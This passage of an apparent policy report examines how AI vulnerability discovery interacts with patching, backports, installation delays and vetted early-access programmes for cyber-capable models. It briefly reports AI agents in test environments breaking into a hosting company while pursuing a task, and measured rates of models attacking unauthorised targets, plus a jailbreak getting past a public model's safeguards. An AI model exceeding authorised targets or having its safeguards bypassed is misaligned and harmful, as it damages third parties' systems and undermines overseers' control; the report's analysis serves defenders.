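The evidence therefore supports planning around Project Zero's assumption that no time passes between patch and exploit, though it doesn't show that most attacks happen that fast. A vendor can't know which of its patches someone will turn into an exploit the same day. Silvanovich also argues that withholding details after a patch can put users at risk by creating "a false sense of secrecy", because users may think they have more time to install the patch than they do.

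### Probes within minutes of the cohttp fix

In August 2026, the maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy saw what looked like an attack on a flaw before he had released the fix. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes the flaw, which was in cohttp, a library for web communication in the programming language OCaml. It was a path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder that a website is meant to share. Someone had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and Madhavapeddy received the report privately.

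He first looked for related problems. Claude Fable refused to help, so he used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found several. His agent also built an exploit in under a minute and ran it against a test server on his machine. He then proposed a fix publicly so that more people could review it. He normally expects review to take a few days and a release to follow within a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the proposal, his web server was receiving requests that matched the bug. He released the fixed version, cohttp 6.3.0, on 22 August.

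Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public repositories. That is plausible, and anyone running one would have had good reason to try the website of the person proposing the fix. But path traversal is an old and common flaw, and scanners send web servers requests that try to exploit it all the time. He doesn't say how many his site received in the hours before he proposed the fix, so the timing could be a coincidence.

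The case shows that a maintainer can't count on having days between proposing a fix and the first probe. It doesn't establish how often attackers respond this quickly, or even that they did here. Maintainers could find out more by comparing server logs from the week before a public fix with those from the hours after it. They could also publish a harmless change that looks like a security fix and see whether matching requests follow.

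Whatever the server logs mean, Madhavapeddy's own agent found the flaw quickly with only a rough hint. A maintainer fixing a serious bug can avoid giving such a hint by reviewing the fix privately and publishing it on the day of the release. But fewer people then check the fix, which matters more if an AI system wrote it.

### Fixes missing from released versions

Sometimes a project publishes a fix in its main code, where developers prepare the next version, but forgets to include it in the latest version that users can install. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security calls this a backport gap. Attackers can read the fix while users who have installed every update are still vulnerable.

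In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi told Bressers (2026) that he scans for these gaps automatically and that his results "are in the thousands". That number shows the problem is common, but not how dangerous it is, because he didn't say how many projects he scanned or how many of the flaws an attacker could reach. In most of the cases he saw, the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the change often referred to the vulnerability's security advisory.

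He blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so someone usually has to copy each fix to those versions by hand. Volunteers would rather spend their time on new features. Some projects have tools that copy a fix automatically when a developer attaches a label to it, but the developers forget the label or the tool fails.

AI may help more with backporting a fix to older versions than with writing the original, because the correct change already exists and the model only has to adapt it. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged all the backports submitted by one AI agent, PortGPT. The finder can also help by running the reproducer against the latest released version before marking a report as fixed.

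### Getting the update installed

Once a fixed version is out, the patch gap depends on the people who run the software. Chrome downloads an update in the background, but the browser stays vulnerable until it restarts. Google says this wait can be significant compared with the one or two days of work before it. The company is developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs. On Macs, Chrome now restarts by itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open.

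Companies are much slower, taking a median of 43 days to patch critical bugs in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures quoted by Axios. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. If attackers start using a flaw five days after its patch is released, a company that takes 43 days to install it is exposed for another 38 days.

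Part of the delay is administrative. Anthropic calls a two-week approval process for changes a security risk in itself, and advises companies to decide in advance who can authorise an emergency update. Some caution is still justified, because updates can break software. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which 3% of automated security updates to software components stopped the program from building. A company with hundreds of components would see such failures regularly, so it needs a way to test updates quickly and undo the bad ones.

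Automatic updates help, though less than one might expect. Lbath and colleagues cite another study, of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41. Some critical systems stay unpatched for months or years.

### Protections that don't need a patch

A vendor can sometimes protect users within hours by switching off the vulnerable feature from its own server, using a switch built into the program called a feature flag. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after a flaw let callers eavesdrop on people who had not answered. Silvanovich explains that the vendor can test the program with the flag on and off long before an emergency, and that changing the flag requires sending very little data.

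Users don't always have to lose the feature, because some vendors can turn off one video or audio decoder during a call and fall back on another. Meta includes two versions of its video-calling library in the same program and can move users between them. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could do the same with two different libraries, since they are less likely to share a flaw. The main limitation is that the vendor has to build the switch in advance and guess which features will cause trouble.

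Detection rules catch only attacks that resemble what the rule's author expected. AI systems that sort security alerts are not reliable enough to make up for this. In one test that Lbath and colleagues cite, such a system missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from an attack.

Isolation may be the only protection for an old factory controller or hospital scanner. The owner moves the device to a separate network and lets it communicate only with the machines that need it. Government guidance recommends this, but Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured how well it works. Isolation should still make an attack harder, because the attacker must first get into one of the permitted machines. It does little against a flaw that can be exploited without a network connection.

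### What early notice buys at each step

Private notice lets a vendor do this work before attackers learn of the flaw. It is worth more at some steps than at others:

| Step | What the vendor can do with early notice |
|---|---|
| Finding the cause and variants | Repair related mistakes in the same release, before the first fix draws attention to them |
| Writing and testing the fix | Complete the usual tests instead of choosing between a late fix and a risky one |
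| Backporting | Release the fix for every supported version on the same day |
| Scheduling | Use a routine release that customers have already planned for |
| Writing the advisory | Publish a tested workaround along with the fix |
| Installation | Prepare a feature flag or detection rules, and warn customers to expect an urgent update |

Suppose a vendor needs 40 days to prepare an update, and its customers then take a median of 43 days to install it. If the flaw becomes public on the day the vendor learns of it, half of the customers are exposed for at least 83 days. If the vendor learns of it 40 days before it becomes public, that falls to 43 days. More notice hardly reduces it further, because customers can't install an update before its release.

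With a few weeks' notice, a browser maker or the maintainer of a small library can complete every step up to installation, but products that contain the library will need more time. A medical device maker that needs six months to finish a patch can still use those weeks to find out which device models are affected and tell hospitals how to isolate them.

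## Giving defenders early access to cyber-capable models

An AI developer can give vendors a head start by letting them use a model on their own code before its public release, without reporting any flaws to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders a cyber-capable model or fewer restrictions on one.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues explained the reasoning for early access by comparing language models to fuzzers. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and fuzzers did, but today they mainly protect software. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, but think attackers could benefit more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. A fuzzer finds a crash and leaves a person to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview can do both. This difference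 makes the early period riskier and strengthens the case for giving defenders access first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic publicly launched the programme on 7 April 2026, but many partners had already used the model, Mythos Preview, for several weeks. They could use it to scan their own software and open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said it did not plan to release the model generally.

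On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more Project Glasswing members in over 15 countries, including many that work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members whose failure would affect so many people protects many users for each organisation admitted, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were one in a thousand of them.

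Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic's own open-source scanning added 5,500. By October, more than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had received a high or critical rating. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

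The 129,000 findings exceed the worldwide total of CVE records for 2026 up to mid-November, so many of them can't have had a record by then. Some were probably in online services or internal software, which a company can repair without users installing an update. Others may still have been waiting for a fix. The survey counted flaws whether or not they had been fixed, and outsiders can't check the figure. Mozilla's 271 is better evidence of protection, because those fixes reached users in a public release.

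### Whom partners may tell

According to Quartz, partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in widely used software could not freely warn other banks that ran it. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes Anthropic as saying there was never a specific non-disclosure agreement for Glasswing. The partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared attackers would target them, and Anthropic had written it into their contracts.

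Lawmakers and others objected that the restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code outside the programme, and confirmed the change publicly on 18 May. Partners may now inform other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

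Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic the same day that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic had started telling partners about the change the week before, so his letter can't have caused it. He also urged OpenAI and other competitors to adopt a similar approach.

The new Glasswing terms let each partner decide whether to share its findings, including whether to tell another company about a flaw in that company's product. Some US banks with access have passed findings to community and regional banks without it.

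### Anthropic's three access tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme that had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on its less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the combined programme, in which every tier includes the Mythos models:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including maintainers and bug bounty hunters | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, such as power grids |
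| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing and exploit development | Research into the most dangerous techniques |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Anthropic reviews applications for it together with the US government.

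Members need the programme because Anthropic's public models block most cyber work (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Those models can still review code and patch known issues, but they may refuse to confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

Every tier permits independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. Companies that use the model in work for customers need Anthropic's approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. A hospital that relies on an outside security company therefore benefits only if Anthropic has approved that company's service.

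By default, Anthropic keeps members' data so that it can look for misuse. The data may include details of unpatched flaws, so a vendor that joins has to trust Anthropic's security as well as its own.

Some companies can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since 21 August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because the customer can't steer the model towards writing an attack. But a list of flaws is also valuable to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own. Claude Security also does little for companies that don't have the source code for the software they run.

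### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI's vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of its wider defence programme, Daybreak. In 2026, OpenAI released four models for vetted security professionals: GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers, each of which loosens a different kind of restriction. Daybreak Blue removes the external safeguards that screen requests to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so that defenders can look for vulnerabilities, analyse malware and test patches. These models still refuse some requests because of their training. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often and to do better at specialised security work.

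OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue access makes almost no difference to these requests, but a maintainer who wants to find and report flaws may not need Red access. In OpenAI's test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

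Approved individuals and organisations can join either tier. They must verify their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to protect their accounts with hardware security keys.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small group of customers in its Red tier, and planned to give the rest of that tier access over the following weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its policy on dangerous capabilities. Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the model broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, though GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. So OpenAI probably restricts GPT-6 Cyber as much because of the requests it will carry out as because of its capabilities.

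OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. In a test that surrounded the assigned task with easy but forbidden targets, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. A low rate matters for early-access programmes because a model could otherwise attack the systems it is meant to help protect.

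Google's Fairwind Program similarly gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

### General release and the US government

In early June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block cyber work that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic appears to have avoided the hardest part of the problem, telling legitimate requests from malicious ones, by blocking many requests of both kinds.

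In June, a US executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order also called for a classified benchmark for assessing these models, according to *Policy Pulse*.

Thirty days is enough to test a model but not to repair most of the flaws it finds, because many vendors need longer to prepare a fix. The framework also gives early access to the government, not to vendors. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies must tell vendors about flaws they discover during testing.

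On 12 June, three days after the release, the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* reports that the stated reason was a narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to read a codebase and fix flaws, and Anthropic said this ability was routine and that competing models also had it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

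The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Vetted defenders had therefore lost Mythos 5 for 19 days because of a problem with the public version's safeguards, though members who could go back to Mythos Preview may have lost less. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6's release at the government's request, and argues that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice. The government also uses these models itself. Babu reports that in May the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find and patch flaws in federal systems.

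OpenAI delayed a release on its own account in August, after testing the model that became GPT-6 Astra, and announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It released Astra in September but did not make all of its cyber abilities equally available, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed end, so vendors can't plan repairs around it. It could give defenders more time if vetted members keep getting new models, as Anthropic promised in October. But it doesn't bind other developers, and attackers need only one capable model they can use freely.

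### Organisations left out

Small open-source projects have the least capacity to use early access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Individual maintainers can apply to Anthropic's Defense tier or to Daybreak, but they still need time to run the model, check its findings and write fixes. OpenAI's Patch the Planet and Anthropic's OSS Scanner search for vulnerabilities on behalf of some projects. Credits also help with the cost, and *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion of them for defenders.

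Hospitals and utilities mostly run software that other companies wrote. A model might help them spot an intrusion or find a badly configured machine, but they usually can't fix flaws in the software themselves, so they depend on their suppliers to have access and use it.

On 8 October, Anthropic began a new programme that sends engineers and threat research, as well as models, to defenders of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as a move beyond just giving defenders access to models. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that 11 firms are involved. The programme starts with power, water, transport and government systems, so hospitals are not among its first priorities, although Glasswing's June expansion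 included healthcare organisations.

When Anthropic (2026) announced this help, six months after it launched Glasswing, it conceded that despite the many flaws the programme's partners had found, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

OpenAI has created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. It also lets security companies build its models into their products, so their customers benefit without having access themselves. This may suit a small hospital better than having its own account, because the hospital probably has no one to operate a model.

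Firms outside the United States have gained some access. By late June, OpenAI had Trusted Access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. But foreign firms' access still depends partly on the US government. A European grid operator that wants Anthropic's Specialized tier needs to pass a review involving that government, and the June export order showed that foreign customers can lose access to a model overnight.

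### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without effective restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and could release them without adequate safeguards.

A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI suggests that the lead over freely available (open-weight) models may be shorter, at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). At that pace, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early October and early November. They may have needed longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in writing exploits. Once they do catch up, no developer can withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

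The lead also depends on when an organisation gained access. Suppose that a vendor takes 40 days to prepare a fix and its customers take a median of 43 days to install it, as in the earlier example of early notice:

| Access from | Lead if open-weight models caught up between 7 October and 7 November | Half of users protected from a flaw found on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (launch partners) | 6 to 7 months | 29 June |
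| 2 June (second group) | About 4 to 5 months | 24 August |
| 6 October (earliest new applicants) | About a month at most | 28 December |

Launch partners had enough time to deal with the flaws they found in the first weeks. But partners keep finding flaws for months, and one found on 31 July would still affect half of the software's users until 22 October. A company admitted in October would finish most of this work after its lead had ended. But it would have newer models than Mythos Preview, which would give it a new lead on flaws that only those models can find. If open-weight models lag by the same amount again, they would match GPT-6 Cyber in May or June 2027.

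Early access to a model, however long, doesn't help defenders fix flaws that the model misses. In Echo's comparison, three models' findings overlapped little, so a vendor that fixes everything Mythos finds could still be exposed to an attacker using a different model of similar strength. Vendors can reduce this risk by searching with several models, including the open-weight ones that attackers are likely to use.

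On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The resale means some attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

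The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its report therefore shows that attackers have caught up in using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses. It doesn't show that they are finding unknown flaws on a scale close to that of Glasswing's partners, so defenders may still have a lead there. If that lead ends, the first public sign may be a series of attacks on flaws that no vendor knew about.

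## Deciding whether vendors need the findings before a model is widely released

Before releasing a model widely, a developer can choose only to give defenders early access. It can also tell vendors about the flaws the model has found, or go further and delay the release until users have installed the fixes. If vendors get only early access, they still have to run the model on their own code, and the developer may never tell anyone about a particular flaw.

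| What happens before wide release | What the developer has to do | Who controls the date |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders get the model | Choose, vet and monitor them, and help with the cost | The developer |
| Vendors also receive the findings | Search other people's software, check the results, locate the maintainers and send the reports | Mostly the developer |
| Users also install the fixes | Follow each fix through its release and installation | Vendors and users |

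In practice, the last plan means waiting until vendors report that some agreed share of users is safe. It can't mean waiting for every user, because some hospital scanners will never get an update and an AI developer can't see who has installed one.

How much a release helps attackers depends on what the public can do with the model. Fable 5's safeguards block most cyber work, for example, so attackers gained much less from its release than they would have if its weights had been open. There is less reason to delay a release until vendors have the findings when the model's safeguards work well.

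### The argument that access is enough

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants wide access to models instead of tiered access. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model. The bank can scan its source code directly and continuously and remove a flaw for good, while the attacker can only exploit it. A vendor also knows which parts of its code outsiders can reach, and it can put a fix into its next release without waiting for someone else to report the flaw.

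A batch of findings also goes out of date as programmers add code, whereas a vendor with access to the model can scan every change. OpenAI's tool Codex Security scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. By then, according to OpenAI, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had marked more than 500,000. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so the repair rate is unknown. But nobody could have handled that many findings through private reports to maintainers.

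The bank example is less convincing for software that a bank buys, because the bank usually can't scan or repair it. Access can also be expensive. Running Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much as running smaller models, according to *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt.

### The argument for sending the findings first

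Many maintainers have no access to these models or no time to use them. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that the companies admitted to such programmes depend on open-source projects with no corporate security budget. A flaw in one of those projects can harm the customers of thousands of companies. Most of these companies have never run the model and may not know that their products contain the code.

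The developer also has some findings already, because testing a model's cyber ability on real software turns up flaws. If it releases the model without reporting them, attackers can use it to find the same flaws, which vendors could have been fixing. A duty to report these flaws is therefore much easier to defend than a duty to search the world's software before every release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have used together. OpenAI reported them to Google, and its August announcement includes the CVE number of a fix. But when OpenAI opened the model to vetted customers on 10 August, it was still disclosing more than 400 privilege escalation flaws in an operating system kernel and critical flaws in a popular database. Releasing the model to a vetted group was reasonable, but a general release at that point would have been harder to justify.

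Sending findings adds to maintainers' backlogs and creates more opportunities for leaks. It can also serve the AI developer's own interests. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns AI companies against using open-source projects as testbeds or disclosures as leverage to win enterprise contracts. A rule that made release conditional on sending findings could worsen these problems, since it would give a company in a hurry a reason to send thousands of poorly checked reports and claim to have met the condition.

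### The argument that repair is the real limit

In a 2025 report, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon helped introduce the idea of "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they support restricted access because it gives defenders time, but they think defenders will waste that time without more help. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that work in a water utility or a hospital, and send engineers to set them up.

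Kraprayoon also argues, with Matthew Mittelsteadt, that finding flaws faster gives attackers more opportunities if the people running the software can't fix it. Hospitals and utilities can't install every patch without disrupting their work, so the two recommend helping them decide which flaws matter and what to do when they can't patch.

Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, similarly concludes that the limits are now the checking of findings, the capacity of maintainers and the speed at which users can absorb patches. It bases this on Anthropic's figures from May. Anthropic had reported about 530 high- and critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI largely agrees with Aspen Digital, writing that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone."

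*AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery*, a position paper from the Cyber Security Coalition, a Belgian industry group, goes further and calls it "mathematically impossible" to clear the backlog by patching alone. It offers no calculation, and whether the backlog can be cleared depends on how many people and models work on repairs. Its advice to divide networks and limit each account's permissions is still useful where no patch is coming, because one successful attack then does less damage.

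If the limit is vendors' capacity to repair flaws, neither access to the model nor its findings will achieve much until somebody pays for the repairs. Findings still have some value to a vendor that can't fix a flaw soon, because knowing about it lets the vendor switch off a dangerous feature or warn its customers.

### The argument against waiting

R Street and Aspen Digital both object that restrictions keep good tools from defenders while attackers turn to other models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview and did better on some hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

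R Street also cites a test by the security company Aisle, in which all eight models tested, including small and cheap ones, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, which removed most of the search, so the test doesn't show that an attacker using a small model would have found the flaw in a whole operating system.

In an Axios report excerpted on Slashdot, Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, says he thinks restricting a model makes more sense if the worry is its ability to write exploits rather than find bugs. If cheap public models can already find a flaw, holding back a better model won't keep the flaw secret, so the vendor needs the finding at once, whatever the release date.

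Restrictions on AI models can hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Aspen Digital reports that commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Safeguards caused that problem, but a delayed release would create much the same one for a defender who can't join an access programme.

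Aspen Digital does accept some sequencing, however. In a separate piece on early access, it warns that releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them adds to the risk, and it calls for public rules on who is eligible. These positions are compatible if many defenders get the model early and the public gets it later, but they conflict if the least prepared defenders never become ready.

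Commey (2026) argues more generally, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A state or a criminal group may be able to steal a model, copy it through its public interface or buy access from a reseller. If such attackers get a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders do, the restriction gives them an advantage. Withholding the model may still be worthwhile, because a release also equips unskilled attackers who would never have found a substitute. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

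### Mozilla

Mozilla had both findings and access to a model. Early in 2026, its work with Anthropic's researchers uncovered more than a dozen confirmed flaws, each with a test case that reproduced it. Mozilla's own security staff then found dozens more, according to the *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026).

Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview, which led to the 271 fixes mentioned earlier. These accounted for 64% of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary of Mozilla's own account. The rest were found through outside reports, other models, fuzzing and manual inspection. Mozilla ran many scans in parallel and connected them to its usual process for handling security bugs.

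Much of this success may have come from Mozilla itself. It employs security engineers and its browser updates automatically, so it might have fixed nearly as many flaws if Anthropic had sent only the findings. Years of earlier work also helped, since the models couldn't get past some of Firefox's existing defences. The case shows what a well-staffed vendor can do with both access and findings, but not how much each contributed. The order of events does suggest that a few well-documented findings are a good way to start.

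### The Firefox flaw fixed before Pwn2Own

The Firefox flaw that OpenAI found with GPT-5.5 was in the part of the browser that runs WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages. The CVE record, as copied in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8390* (2026), credits OpenAI and is dated 12 May, two days before the contest.

OpenAI linked the fix to the withdrawal of five of the six Firefox entries, and the contest's records are consistent with that count. Only three Firefox attempts remained on the schedule published on 13 May in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). Two of the three teams withdrew the next day, and the third failed to get its exploit working in time on 15 May.

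The organisers give a different cause. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Dustin Childs says the fix that invalidated other entries came from a report by the researcher ggwhyp. The contest had turned ggwhyp away after a surge of late entries, so ggwhyp reported the attack to Mozilla instead. Mozilla fixed those flaws in Firefox 150.0.3, the same release that fixed OpenAI's.

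At least one entry depended on the flaw that OpenAI reported. In *FFFFirefox*, the contestant Ben Koo, writing as kiddo-pwn, identifies the flaw by its CVE number and says it was still present after Mozilla's 423 fixes in April. He also heard secondhand that many teams lost their entries to the same patch. The other four teams' entries may have depended on OpenAI's flaw, one of ggwhyp's, or something else that the update changed.

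One confirmed case is good evidence for sending findings even to vendors that already have a capable model. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview for weeks and had just fixed hundreds of flaws, but it had missed one for which an outsider had a working exploit. Another company's model found the flaw, and that company reported it.

The Firefox case isn't strictly a test of early vendor sharing. GPT-5.5 was already public, with strict safeguards, when Axios wrote about it on 5 May, so Firefox users got the fix at least a week after the release. Koo doesn't say how he found the flaw, so it's unclear whether releasing GPT-5.5 later would have made a difference to him.

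### Projects without either

LiteLLM, an open-source tool that passes requests to different AI models, is a rough comparison from the same contest. Three teams attacked it and all three succeeded, according to the results Childs published for the first and second days. One team used only bugs that were already known, and another's bugs partly overlapped with those of an earlier attempt. The results don't show whether LiteLLM's developers had a cyber-capable model or had received findings from one, so it may not be a project with neither.

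Lack of help from AI companies is only one possible explanation. LiteLLM is much younger than Firefox and hasn't had a browser's years of hardening, so it would probably have been easier to attack anyway. The bugs that were already known also suggest that fixes were slow. Ollama, a tool for running AI models on one's own computer, had the same problem. Trend Micro writes that a team attacked it with two bugs, one of which was already known but not patched. Reporting that bug again would have achieved little.

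FatFs, the memory-card library, is a harder case. Its maintainer didn't respond to runZero's findings and probably wouldn't have used an account with an AI company either. To protect the users of such a library, the company would have to pay somebody to write a patch and then get it to the manufacturers that ship the code.

### An illustration with 1,000 flaws

A simple calculation can show how access, findings and repair combine. Suppose a new model could find flaws in software that contains 1,000 of them. All the percentages here are assumed, not measured.

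Vendors with access are responsible for 60% of the flaws. They find 80% of those, fix 70% of what they find, and get 80% of the fixes installed. The developer searches the software that contains another 35% of the flaws and sends its findings to vendors without access. It also finds 80%, but these vendors have less capacity and fix only 30% of the flaws reported to them. Nobody searches for the remaining 5%.

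| | Flaws covered | Found | Fixed | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors with access | 600 | 480 | 336 | 269 |
| Vendors that receive findings | 350 | 280 | 84 | 67 |
| The same vendors with twice the repair rate | 350 | 280 | 168 | 134 |

Access alone leaves about 731 of the 1,000 flaws open. Sending the findings reduces this to about 664. Paying for repairs in the second group, if it doubles that group's repair rate, reduces it further to about 597. Each step closes about 67 flaws, but the paid repairs can't happen without the findings.

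To see which assumptions matter most, raise them to 100% one at a time, starting from the 664:

| Assumption raised to 100% | Further flaws closed |
|---|---|
| Repair by vendors that receive findings (from 30%) | 157 |
| Repair by vendors with access (from 70%) | 115 |
| Discovery or installation among vendors with access (from 80%) | 67 each |
| Discovery or installation among vendors that receive findings (from 80%) | 17 each |

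Repair matters most in both groups, partly because it starts lowest and so has the most room to improve. Somebody has already found 424 of the 664 flaws left open.

By the same calculation, if a longer wait raised installation from 80% to 95% in both groups, it would close about 63 more flaws, slightly fewer than doubling the second group's repair rate would.

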